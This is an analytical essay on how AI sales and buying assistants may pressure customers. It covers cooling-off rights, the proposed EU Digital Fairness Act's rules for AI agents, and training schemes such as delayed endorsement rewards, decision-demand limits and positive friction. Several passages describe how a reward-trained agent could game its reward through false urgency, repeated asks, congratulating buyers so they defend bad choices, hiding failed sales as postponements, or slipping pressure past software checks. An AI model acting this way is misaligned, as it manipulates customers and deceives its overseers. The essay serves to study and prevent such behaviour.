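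In The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’*, Harrison said that sellers use the right to cancel as a sales tactic and teach it in their training. A hesitant customer is more likely to sign immediately if she hears that she can always cancel, and once she has signed, she probably won't. An assistant could give the phone customer the same reassurance, which would help the seller cut short the deliberation that legislators meant the right to protect.

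This evidence is limited. The New Daily's report doesn't give the number of participants or what they stood to lose, and people in a study may not bother to cancel a purchase that hardly affects them. The 30% figure doesn't show how many people wanted the product when asked, because a response could be a yes or a no. The Consumer Action Law Centre commissioned the study and used it to campaign for a "double opt-in", under which a sale would count only if the buyer agreed again several days later. The findings could still be right, but a single commissioned study is weak evidence for changing the law.

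The industry's reply is weak too. Anne Whitehouse, the head of Sales Assured, which represented face-to-face sales companies, said that only about four in 10,000 door-to-door sales led to a complaint. (The report also gives this figure as 0.0004 per cent, which is a hundred times lower.) But people who never get round to cancelling are unlikely to complain either. Her other argument is stronger. She said that doorstep and telephone sellers compete on price, and that a second call would be another barrier for customers who could save money by switching.

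### Cancelling afterwards or waiting beforehand

In theory, a right to cancel should remove the pressure to decide that a time-limited offer creates. In Armstrong and Zhou's example, a customer valued a handset at £300 and bought it for £100 because the offer would expire when she left. If she could cancel for free, she could buy it, spend £20 worth of effort comparing rivals, and keep whichever was better. On average she would gain £36 by looking, just as if the company had held its price for her.

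That result depends on cancelling being easy. Suppose she would pay £20 to avoid filling in the form, repacking the handset and posting it. She would then switch only to a rival that beat the first offer by more than £20, and her average gain from looking would fall to about £27. If she would pay £40 to avoid cancelling, her average gain would be £20, which only just covers the cost of looking. Above £40, even a buyer who never makes a mistake stops comparing, and the deadline has the same effect as if she had no right to cancel.

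Real buyers face two further obstacles. One is inertia, which Harrison calls status quo bias. People tend to leave things as they are, even when changing them would cost little and help a lot. Doing nothing keeps the customer on her old plan until she agrees, and after that it keeps her in a 24-month contract.

The other is the wish to justify a choice already made. Eidenmüller draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who thinks of herself as sensible and has just signed a poor contract can reduce the discomfort by noticing its good points and ignoring the rest. More time doesn't necessarily help her, because she may spend it finding reasons to keep what she bought. If she had waited before signing, she would not yet have had a decision to defend.

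The law could reverse the default by letting a contract lapse unless the buyer confirms it. Inertia would then protect some people from contracts they don't want, but others would lose contracts they do want. Suppose 100 customers agree to the 24-month plan, and after a week's thought 70 still want it and 30 don't. The table shows what happens if 30% or 80% of those who need to act do so.

| Rule | Share who act | Unwanted contracts kept | Wanted contracts lost |
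|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel or it continues | 30% | 21 | 0 |
| Confirm or it lapses | 30% | 0 | 49 |
| Cancel or it continues | 80% | 6 | 0 |
| Confirm or it lapses | 80% | 0 | 14 |

With these numbers, the confirmation rule produces more mistakes because most customers want the plan, but its mistakes usually cost customers less. A customer whose contract lapses can sign up again if the offer is still open, while one who keeps an unwanted 24-month plan pays £480 more than she would on the rolling plan. The case for confirmation is therefore strongest for contracts that are expensive, hard to leave and often regretted. A reminder that asks for an answer helps under either rule.

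Eidenmüller rejected the confirmation rule, arguing that most buyers would confirm, so the rule would add a step to every sale for the sake of a minority. It would also tempt people to use goods for the whole period and then let the contract lapse. German retailers already report customers who borrow wedding dresses and evening wear this way. These objections matter less for a phone plan that doesn't start until the customer confirms.

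Evidence from outside consumer law suggests that compulsory waits can prevent serious harm. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied American state laws that require a wait, typically of a few days, between starting to buy a gun and receiving it. It compared changes in deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states with and without such laws. The laws were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides and a smaller reduction in gun suicides. The paper found a similar drop in homicides after a federal law imposed a five-day wait in 1994 on states that had none.

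A violent impulse may fade within days, while a customer can be wrong about a phone plan for months. A waiting period for guns also keeps the gun out of the buyer's hands while the impulse lasts, so it can save a life even if the buyer never reconsiders the purchase. The study compares waiting with not waiting, and doesn't test a right to return the gun. It shows that a short delay before someone gets what they asked for can matter a great deal, but not that shoppers choose better when they have to wait.

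A right to cancel does not by itself lead a sales agent to give customers more time to decide, because customers cancel after the conversation that earned the agent its reward. A rule requiring customers to confirm their purchases later would give the company a reason to count only confirmed sales, but it could also lead the agent to press customers to confirm.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

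The EU may soon regulate buying agents directly. The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and either could seek changes. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force.

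The proposed Digital Fairness Act lists 62 practices that would be illegal in all circumstances. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, ten of them are dark patterns, including creating a false impression that goods are scarce. The 2005 directive already bans sellers from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* and names low-stock warnings among the practices that pressure people.

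*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the list also includes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, an entry that could matter more for conversations. The ban might apply if the phone customer says no and the assistant keeps asking. If she says she wants to think about it, she has not yet decided, so the assistant might be free to ask again, depending on the final wording. A regulator could still rely on Article 10, a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

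The proposal also uses the confirmation rule that Eidenmüller rejected, but only for free trials. Customers would get a reminder when a trial ends, and the trial would become a paid contract only if they expressly agreed (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*). The rule suits trials because the customer has learned something since signing up and loses little if the contract lapses. Christoph Busch, a law professor, welcomes the rule but warns that a company could avoid it by charging a token one euro for the trial.

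Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that can conclude contracts for its user. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 covers both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. When someone first uses such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings and could change it at any time:

- The agent asks them to confirm every contract.
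- It asks only about contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a price above a certain limit.
- It never asks, and buys on its own.

Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give key information, including the price and the seller's identity. If its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the user had chosen. A phone company's own agent would presumably have to ask every time. Article 27 reduces the information duties when software acts for both sides of a sale.

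Dolejš reports that Busch, whose work on AI agents the Commission cites in its impact assessment, considers these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch sees the duty to disclose as a way to keep agents from becoming "double agents". But Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, including loans and life insurance, two of the products for which Eidenmüller thought a compulsory right to cancel was justified.

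Critics of the wider proposal have mostly not yet addressed the agent rules. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the Commission expects people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design. Her main example is Article 17, which would let users switch off addictive features such as autoplay. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but decided against it, partly out of concern for business models and users' experience. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, whose constant requests for consent made people impatient with the law itself.

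People may stop reading a buying agent's confirmation requests if they get many of them. Someone who has approved forty grocery orders may approve the next request without reading it, even if it is for a two-year contract.

The draft would let the Commission add new digital practices to the blacklist by itself, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, want it to be able to update the whole list, including practices used offline. Otherwise, banning a new trick used on the doorstep would require new legislation, even though the Commission could ban the same trick in a chat window by itself. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) criticises the 12-month lead time as short for a law that would require companies across the EU to redesign their websites and apps.

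Article 26 lets people decide on each purchase but doesn't give them time to think about it. The agent could ask for confirmation immediately, and the user could give it in a second. Every confirmation request is a decision demand, in the sense used for conversations, so a conflict of interest would lead to more of them. The seller would determine whether the user could wait a week to answer without losing the offer.

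If users choose the third setting, the agent would buy without asking them. According to the proposal's explanatory recitals, they would keep their consumer rights, so the 14-day right to cancel would still cover most online purchases. But they could deliberate about a particular purchase only after the agent had made it. To undo the purchase, they would have to notice the contract and then cancel it, and few of Sovern's or Harrison's buyers cancelled.

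## Training and design that give people time

A right to cancel helps only the few buyers who use it, and only after the conversation ends. Developers can act earlier by changing how much the agent is penalized for taking longer, rewarding a decision only once they know how it turned out, or restricting what the agent may write. Each approach can fail, because an agent may learn to score well without giving anyone more time.

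### Changing what time costs

The simplest change is to stop discounting by setting γ to 1. In the phone example, the customer accepts with probability 0.60 if the agent presses her now and 0.70 after four turns of explanation, so without a discount, explaining first has the higher expected reward. Ma and colleagues point out that an agent with a turn limit has no mathematical need for a discount, since a limited number of bounded rewards can't add up to infinity. Their agents also didn't ramble with γ at 1, and their attempts were about as long as those of agents trained by a standard method that gives each attempt a single score.

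Even with the discount removed, the agent can still ask immediately and ask again after a refusal, and it earns as much reward as it would by explaining first. It also loses no reward by asking for the customer's postcode three times.

A penalty on only wasted turns would discourage the repeated postcode question. If a penalty of 0.05 applies to every turn, four turns of explanation reduce the value of explaining by 0.20 to 0.50, which is less than the value of pressing. If the explanation is exempt, its value returns to 0.70. Deciding which turns are wasted is hard. Tseng and colleagues' rule against unproductive turns, for example, would also penalize the agent when a customer thinks aloud about whether she needs a new handset.

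Ma and colleagues' method of rewarding progress suggests a gentler rule. When the agent has to reset some alarms, reading the list of alarms earns no direct reward because it meets none of the user's requirements. But the agent isn't penalized for reading the list, and that turn receives the same credit as the next one. If the agent undoes a completed step, it loses the reward for that step, so it can't gain reward by doing and undoing the same thing.

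A phone company could write a similar checklist for advice. The assistant might earn credit once for each of four things: finding out how much data the customer uses, giving the total cost over 24 months, naming a cheaper plan, and saying whether the choice can wait. Turns in which the customer thinks aloud would then not lower the assistant's score.

An agent could complete this checklist in one dense message that the customer never reads, because a transcript records what the agent wrote, not what the customer understood. The method also needs several steps that software can verify. Ma and colleagues note that with only one or two, it does little more than score the whole attempt. They also warn against using the agent's own predictions to measure progress, citing work in which agents got better at the predictions without completing more tasks. For the same reason, a sales agent shouldn't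 judge whether its customer is still thinking.

### Scoring "I will think about it"

Developers also have to choose how to value a conversation that ends without a decision. Suppose that, of 100 customers who hear the explanation, 40 accept immediately, 40 say they will think about it and 20 refuse. Thirty of the undecided customers buy later, bringing total sales to 70, as in the original example. If the agent instead presses customers to decide during the conversation, 60 accept and 40 refuse.

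| Score for a postponed decision | Explaining is worth | Pressing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the same as a refusal | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75, the share who later buy | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| None (the conversation is left out) | 0.67 | 0.60 |

A score of 0 favours pressing, and any score above 0.50 makes explaining the better choice.

However, a fixed score of 0.75 is higher than the 0.70 that explaining earns on average, so the agent would score highest by telling every customer to go away and think. Someone who had already spent all week comparing plans and wanted to sign up would have to come back and start again.

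Leaving postponed conversations out of training avoids this problem but lets the agent hide its failures. It could offer to "leave things open" with the 20 customers who were about to refuse. Only the 40 who accepted would then count, so its average would rise from 0.67 to 1.00 even though it made no more sales.

The company can reduce both problems by scoring each postponed conversation by what the customer later does. If a customer was going to refuse and the agent persuaded them to postpone instead, that conversation would then usually score 0.

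### Rewarding decisions that people still endorse

A company that is going to wait for a result anyway could make the reward depend on whether the customer still endorses her decision a month later, not only on whether she buys. Suppose 70% of customers who accepted under pressure still endorse their decision, compared with 90% of those who accepted after an explanation. The expected reward is then 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for pressing and 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 for explaining.

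With this reward, explaining has the higher value even after discounting. At a γ of 0.95, four turns of delay reduce its value to about 0.51, still well above 0.42. The two options break even at a γ of about 0.90, compared with 0.962 when the reward was for the sale alone. The break-even turn penalty roughly doubles, from 0.025 to 0.0525. Discounting for the month itself doesn't affect the choice, because it reduces both values by the same proportion.

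The delayed reward also removes the advantage of asking early and then asking again. If 60 of 100 customers accept under pressure and another 10 accept after an explanation, with the same endorsement rates as before, asking early and again is worth 0.51 without a discount, compared with 0.63 for explaining first.

These endorsement rates are invented, and no published experiment appears to have trained a sales agent on such a reward. The gap in endorsement rates needed to make pressing the worse choice depends heavily on γ. At a γ of 0.95, people would have to endorse only 74% of unpressured decisions, against 70% of pressured ones. At the 0.9 that Jiang and colleagues used, even 90% is not quite enough, because pressing still scores higher, at 0.42 against 0.41.

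A company would also have trouble measuring endorsement. In the career-reflection trial, Nepal and colleagues had one-month data for 89 of the 138 people in the national sample assigned to the agent. A phone company's customers have less reason to reply than volunteers in a study. Randomly missing replies do little harm, but customers who regret their decision may be the least willing to answer. Others may reply but defend a choice they privately regret, as Eidenmüller's account of cognitive dissonance would suggest. The table shows how each problem would change the example.

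| What the company finds out | Pressing | Explaining | Break-even γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's true opinion | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.904 |
| Half of those with regrets don't reply, and the company leaves them out | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.929 |
| Half of those with regrets defend their choice | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.936 |
| Nobody with regrets admits it | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.962 |

The delayed reward gets weaker as more regrets go unrecorded, and in the last row it works no better than a reward for the sale. It never favours pressing customers more than the ordinary reward does, as long as pressured and unpressured customers hide their regrets equally often. If pressured customers hid theirs more often, perhaps because they had more to justify, the reward could once again favour pressing them.

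It could help if the company's follow-up showed the customer the £32 plan next to the £12 one and asked which she would choose today if switching were free. Asking "Are you happy with your plan?" invites her to defend it. The company should probably ask on a form rather than through the assistant. Nepal and colleagues cite experiments showing that people are polite to computers and answer a question differently when a computer asks it directly, so a customer may answer more kindly when the assistant that sold her the plan is asking.

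Cancellations are a poor substitute for asking, because so many people who could cancel never do.

Even honest answers are noisy. A customer may regret her plan because the network failed in her street or she lost her job, and her answer would count against the agent. Such random events average out only over many conversations. A company could detect the gap between 0.42 and 0.63 with about 45 conversations of each kind, but it would need around 5,000 of each to detect a gap of two percentage points, which might be all that one change in wording produces.

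Waiting for customer follow-ups also slows training. Developers can simulate thousands of conversations in a day, but a simulated customer can't report how she feels after her first bill. They could use a few months of real follow-ups to train a second model that predicts endorsement from a transcript, then use those predictions to reward the agent. The agent might then learn to use phrases that satisfied customers tend to hear, whether or not its own customers end up satisfied.

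Without such a predictor, the agent could still raise its score in unhelpful ways. It could end each sale by congratulating the customer on an excellent choice, which would give her a reason to defend it later. It might also avoid selling to people who seem likely to complain. A refusal still adds nothing to its score, even if the customer is glad a month later that she turned the plan down. To reward good refusals as well as good purchases, the company would have to follow up with people who bought nothing, which has little obvious commercial appeal.

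### Limiting how often the agent may ask

A limit on decision demands doesn't require anyone to know what the customer will think in a month. After linking repeated demands to career doubt, Nepal and colleagues proposed giving a reflection agent a "decision-demand budget" with three rules:

1. **Ask for each decision once.** If the person combines the options, says "I'm not sure" or wants to decide later, that counts as an answer.
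2. **Don't praise an option while asking the person to choose.** In the trial, 45% of the agent's demands came with praise or reassurance in the same message.
3. **Save the wrap-up for the end.** The agent can pull the person's choices together into a plan in a written summary when the session closes.

Software would check each reply against these rules before sending it, so a company could apply them to a model it had bought. Writing the rules into the agent's instructions would be less reliable. The career agent kept to its two-sentence limit in 82% of messages early in a session but in 62% after the fifteenth turn.

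The case for the limit rests on a correlation, and nobody has yet tested whether the limit reduces doubt. Nepal and colleagues say only that someone will notice if rewritten rules fail. The limit has a known drawback for a company that wants people to commit, because more than half of the career agent's repeated demands produced a commitment.

A sales agent could follow the first rule and still pressure the customer. After she says she wants to think, it could write that most people in her position choose the 24-month plan, or ask which colour of handset she would like. Neither message asks her to decide, but the second treats the decision as made. The agent could also move its praise to the message before the demand. If a company trained the agent with the software check in place and rewarded only sales, training would favour whatever pressure the check missed. People would need to read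 a sample of transcripts regularly and extend the definition of a demand to cover what they find.

The first rule can also be too strict. Suppose the customer says she is unsure because she doesn't know whether the rolling plan works abroad. Once the assistant tells her it does, asking again is reasonable because her reason for hesitating is gone. A sensible exception would allow a second request after the customer gets information she asked for, or when she returns to the subject herself.

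Instructing the agent to challenge people had almost no effect, so Nepal and colleagues suggest having a second model write one counterpoint per session and logging whether the agent delivers it. For the phone customer, the counterpoint might be that her old handset still works. The second model should not share the agent's sales target, because it could then write a counterpoint too weak to make her reconsider.

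### Positive friction

Rules like these restrain an agent, while the positive friction that İnan and colleagues propose gives it something to do. The moves that slow a conversation down may not be strictly necessary for the task, so a penalty for every unnecessary turn would discourage them. They come in five types:

- **Revealing an assumption:** "I assume you mean the centre of town."
- **Pausing to reflect:** "Let me think", or a return to an earlier topic after the plan changes.
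- **Reinforcing:** repeating an earlier message for emphasis.
- **Overspecifying:** giving more detail than the person asked for, such as restating every condition of a booking.
- **Probing:** asking about the person's situation, earlier messages or next steps.

These moves are hard to label consistently. When İnan and colleagues trained students to label them in conversations, the highest agreement between any two students was only about 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That could make friction hard to reward automatically. Some of the moves also need care in a sale, because an agent that repeats its offer "for emphasis" is pressuring the buyer.

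İnan and colleagues tested three of the types by adding definitions and examples to an agent's instructions. In one set of tasks, the agent booked hotels, restaurants and other services for a user played by GPT-4o-mini. In the other, it did household tasks in a text-based simulation, where the version without friction worked in silence.

| Moves added | Bookings: success | Bookings: turns | Household tasks: success | Household tasks: turns of dialogue |
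|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 4.8 | 51.5% | 0 |
| Revealing assumptions | 59.0% | 4.5 | 52.2% | 6.1 |
| Probing | 59.9% | 4.6 | 59.0% | 8.5 |
| Overspecifying | 61.9% | 4.7 | 52.9% | 9.8 |
| All three | 62.8% | 4.8 | 46.1% | 13.2 |

The booking agent succeeded more often with every kind of friction, and its conversations didn't get longer. This is surprising, because friction is meant to slow people down, and İnan and colleagues themselves describe frictive conversations as longer. The extra questions and details probably replaced other turns, such as corrections after a misunderstanding. The objection that friction wastes time therefore doesn't hold, at least on these tasks.

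On household tasks, asking questions raised the agent's success rate by more than seven points and cut its physical actions from 19.9 to 6.1. But the agent did worse when it used all three kinds of friction than when it said nothing. İnan and colleagues suspect that talking left it too few of its allowed steps to do the task. If so, developers who want an agent to pause and ask would also have to raise its step limit.

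None of this shows that friction helps people deliberate, because the simulated user had a fixed goal from the start. The agent succeeded by finding the right hotel and supplying the details the user had asked for. Friction helped the agent understand that goal, whereas a phone customer may still be working out hers. There is some evidence from people, though. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and made them rely less on AI. In another study they describe, coloured highlights marked doubtful or contested claims in a text. People skimmed when there were too few highlights and found the text a burden when there were too many.

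Ordinary training may discourage friction even when it doesn't penalize time. Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies, and İnan and colleagues note that raters typically don't judge an interaction over many steps. A reply that settles the matter now looks better to them than one that raises a doubt and prevents a mistake three turns later. İnan and colleagues also cite research finding that models became reluctant to express uncertainty because raters had usually rejected uncertain replies. Showing raters the whole conversation and its result would help, though it would bring back the problems of delayed reward.

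A company that earns money from long sessions could easily call its delays "positive friction". An assistant that asks six reflective questions before giving a price may be helping the customer think, or it may be keeping her away from a competitor's website. The delay looks more like help if she can spend the time elsewhere. Telling her "Your current plan continues, so this can wait" lets her leave and probably shortens the conversation.

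Companies can also apply friction selectively. A phone company might let customers join in one message but require them to discuss their goals before they can cancel. A simple test is whether the assistant slows people down as much before a purchase as before a cancellation.

İnan and colleagues accept that too much probing will frustrate people and suggest adjusting the amount to each user. But an assistant can misjudge who needs to slow down. Someone who has compared plans all week may feel patronised if the assistant asks whether she has considered the alternatives, and it has no authority to decide that she hasn't thought enough. It can mention a cheaper plan in a sentence and then do as she asks.

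### What developers write down

Two AI companies have included respect for people's own choices in their guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version of the Model Spec organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty, another of the five, requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and how certain it is, which would rule out inventing a deadline.

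The new version also adds guidance on using context, including earlier conversations and stored memories, to work out what a person intends. An assistant could then avoid repeating the whole explanation to the customer who has compared plans all week. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, so a phone company could still instruct its assistant to sell.

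Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It rules out influencing people by creating false urgency, exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Under the constitution, whether it is acceptable for people to rely on the model depends partly on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to what a delayed reward would measure. Anthropic says that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

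Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the updated document and says it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the company's tests of how well models follow the document, but it came out in March, seven months before the new version.

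Models from both companies often fell short on HumanAgencyBench and ImpactBench, which test how well models protect users' agency, although the researchers deliberately made both tests difficult.

The career agent did not follow its instructions about manner, which is another reason for caution, but a weaker one because those instructions were in a prompt. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, which may work better, but only measurement can show whether it does.

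General principles may also leave the difficult cases open. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A fake countdown timer would be an obvious case. It is harder to say what an assistant should do when a customer wants time to think, the company's offer really does end tonight, and the company set that deadline to prevent her from thinking.

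### Deciding when to slow down

The right amount of friction depends on the decision. In *Combodied Agents*, a proposal for agents that support people over long periods, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest handing routine, low-risk and reversible tasks almost entirely to the agent. Health and other high-stakes matters may call for explanation, consent or the involvement of another person. Their opening example is an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. Another reminder would help if she forgot, but not if she has side effects or has refused the medicine. A phone customer's hesitation can also have different causes, so asking what is holding her back is usually more useful than asking again for a decision.

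A workable rule could depend on how much is at stake, how easily the person can undo the choice, whether there is a real deadline, and what the person has asked for. The table applies the rule to a phone company's assistant.

| Situation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A customer orders a £6 charging cable that she can return | Takes the order |
| She asks about the 24-month plan | Gives the total cost, names the £12 rolling plan, says the choice can wait and asks once |
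| The price really will rise on 1 March | Adds the date and the new price, and says she has until then |
| She has compared plans all week and asks to sign up | Confirms the price and length of the contract, then signs her up |
| She says she wants to think | Offers a written summary and stops asking |
| Someone has stolen her phone and is running up charges | Offers to block the SIM card at once and explains the details afterwards |

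In an emergency, acting quickly matters more than giving people time to deliberate. Tan and colleagues warn that even small artificial waits could be risky in healthcare, finance or safety. An assistant should not invite a customer to reflect while a thief is running up her bill. Urgent language is appropriate in such cases because the urgency is real and comes from the situation rather than the seller.

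Emergencies should take priority, and the customer's stated wish should usually come next. If she asks for a quick answer, the assistant should give her one and add at most a sentence about anything expensive she may have missed. If she asks for time, the assistant should let her take it, even when the company's offer is about to end. It can tell her the deadline once, accurately, and leave the decision to her.

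Stakes and reversibility matter most when a user has expressed no preference. To judge how easily she could undo a contract, the assistant should consider what happens if she does nothing after agreeing. If she would be left in a 24-month contract, the assistant should slow down before she agrees, even if the law gives her 14 days to cancel.

The rule's effect depends on who applies it. A company could classify a £768 contract as low-stakes, and an agent rewarded for quick sales could take "I'm in a bit of a rush" as permission to leave out the cheaper plan. To prevent this, the company could set the thresholds in advance, such as treating any contract above £100 or longer than three months as high-stakes. It could also require the assistant to mention the cheaper plan however short its answer. Software could check both requirements against the price list before the customer sees the message.
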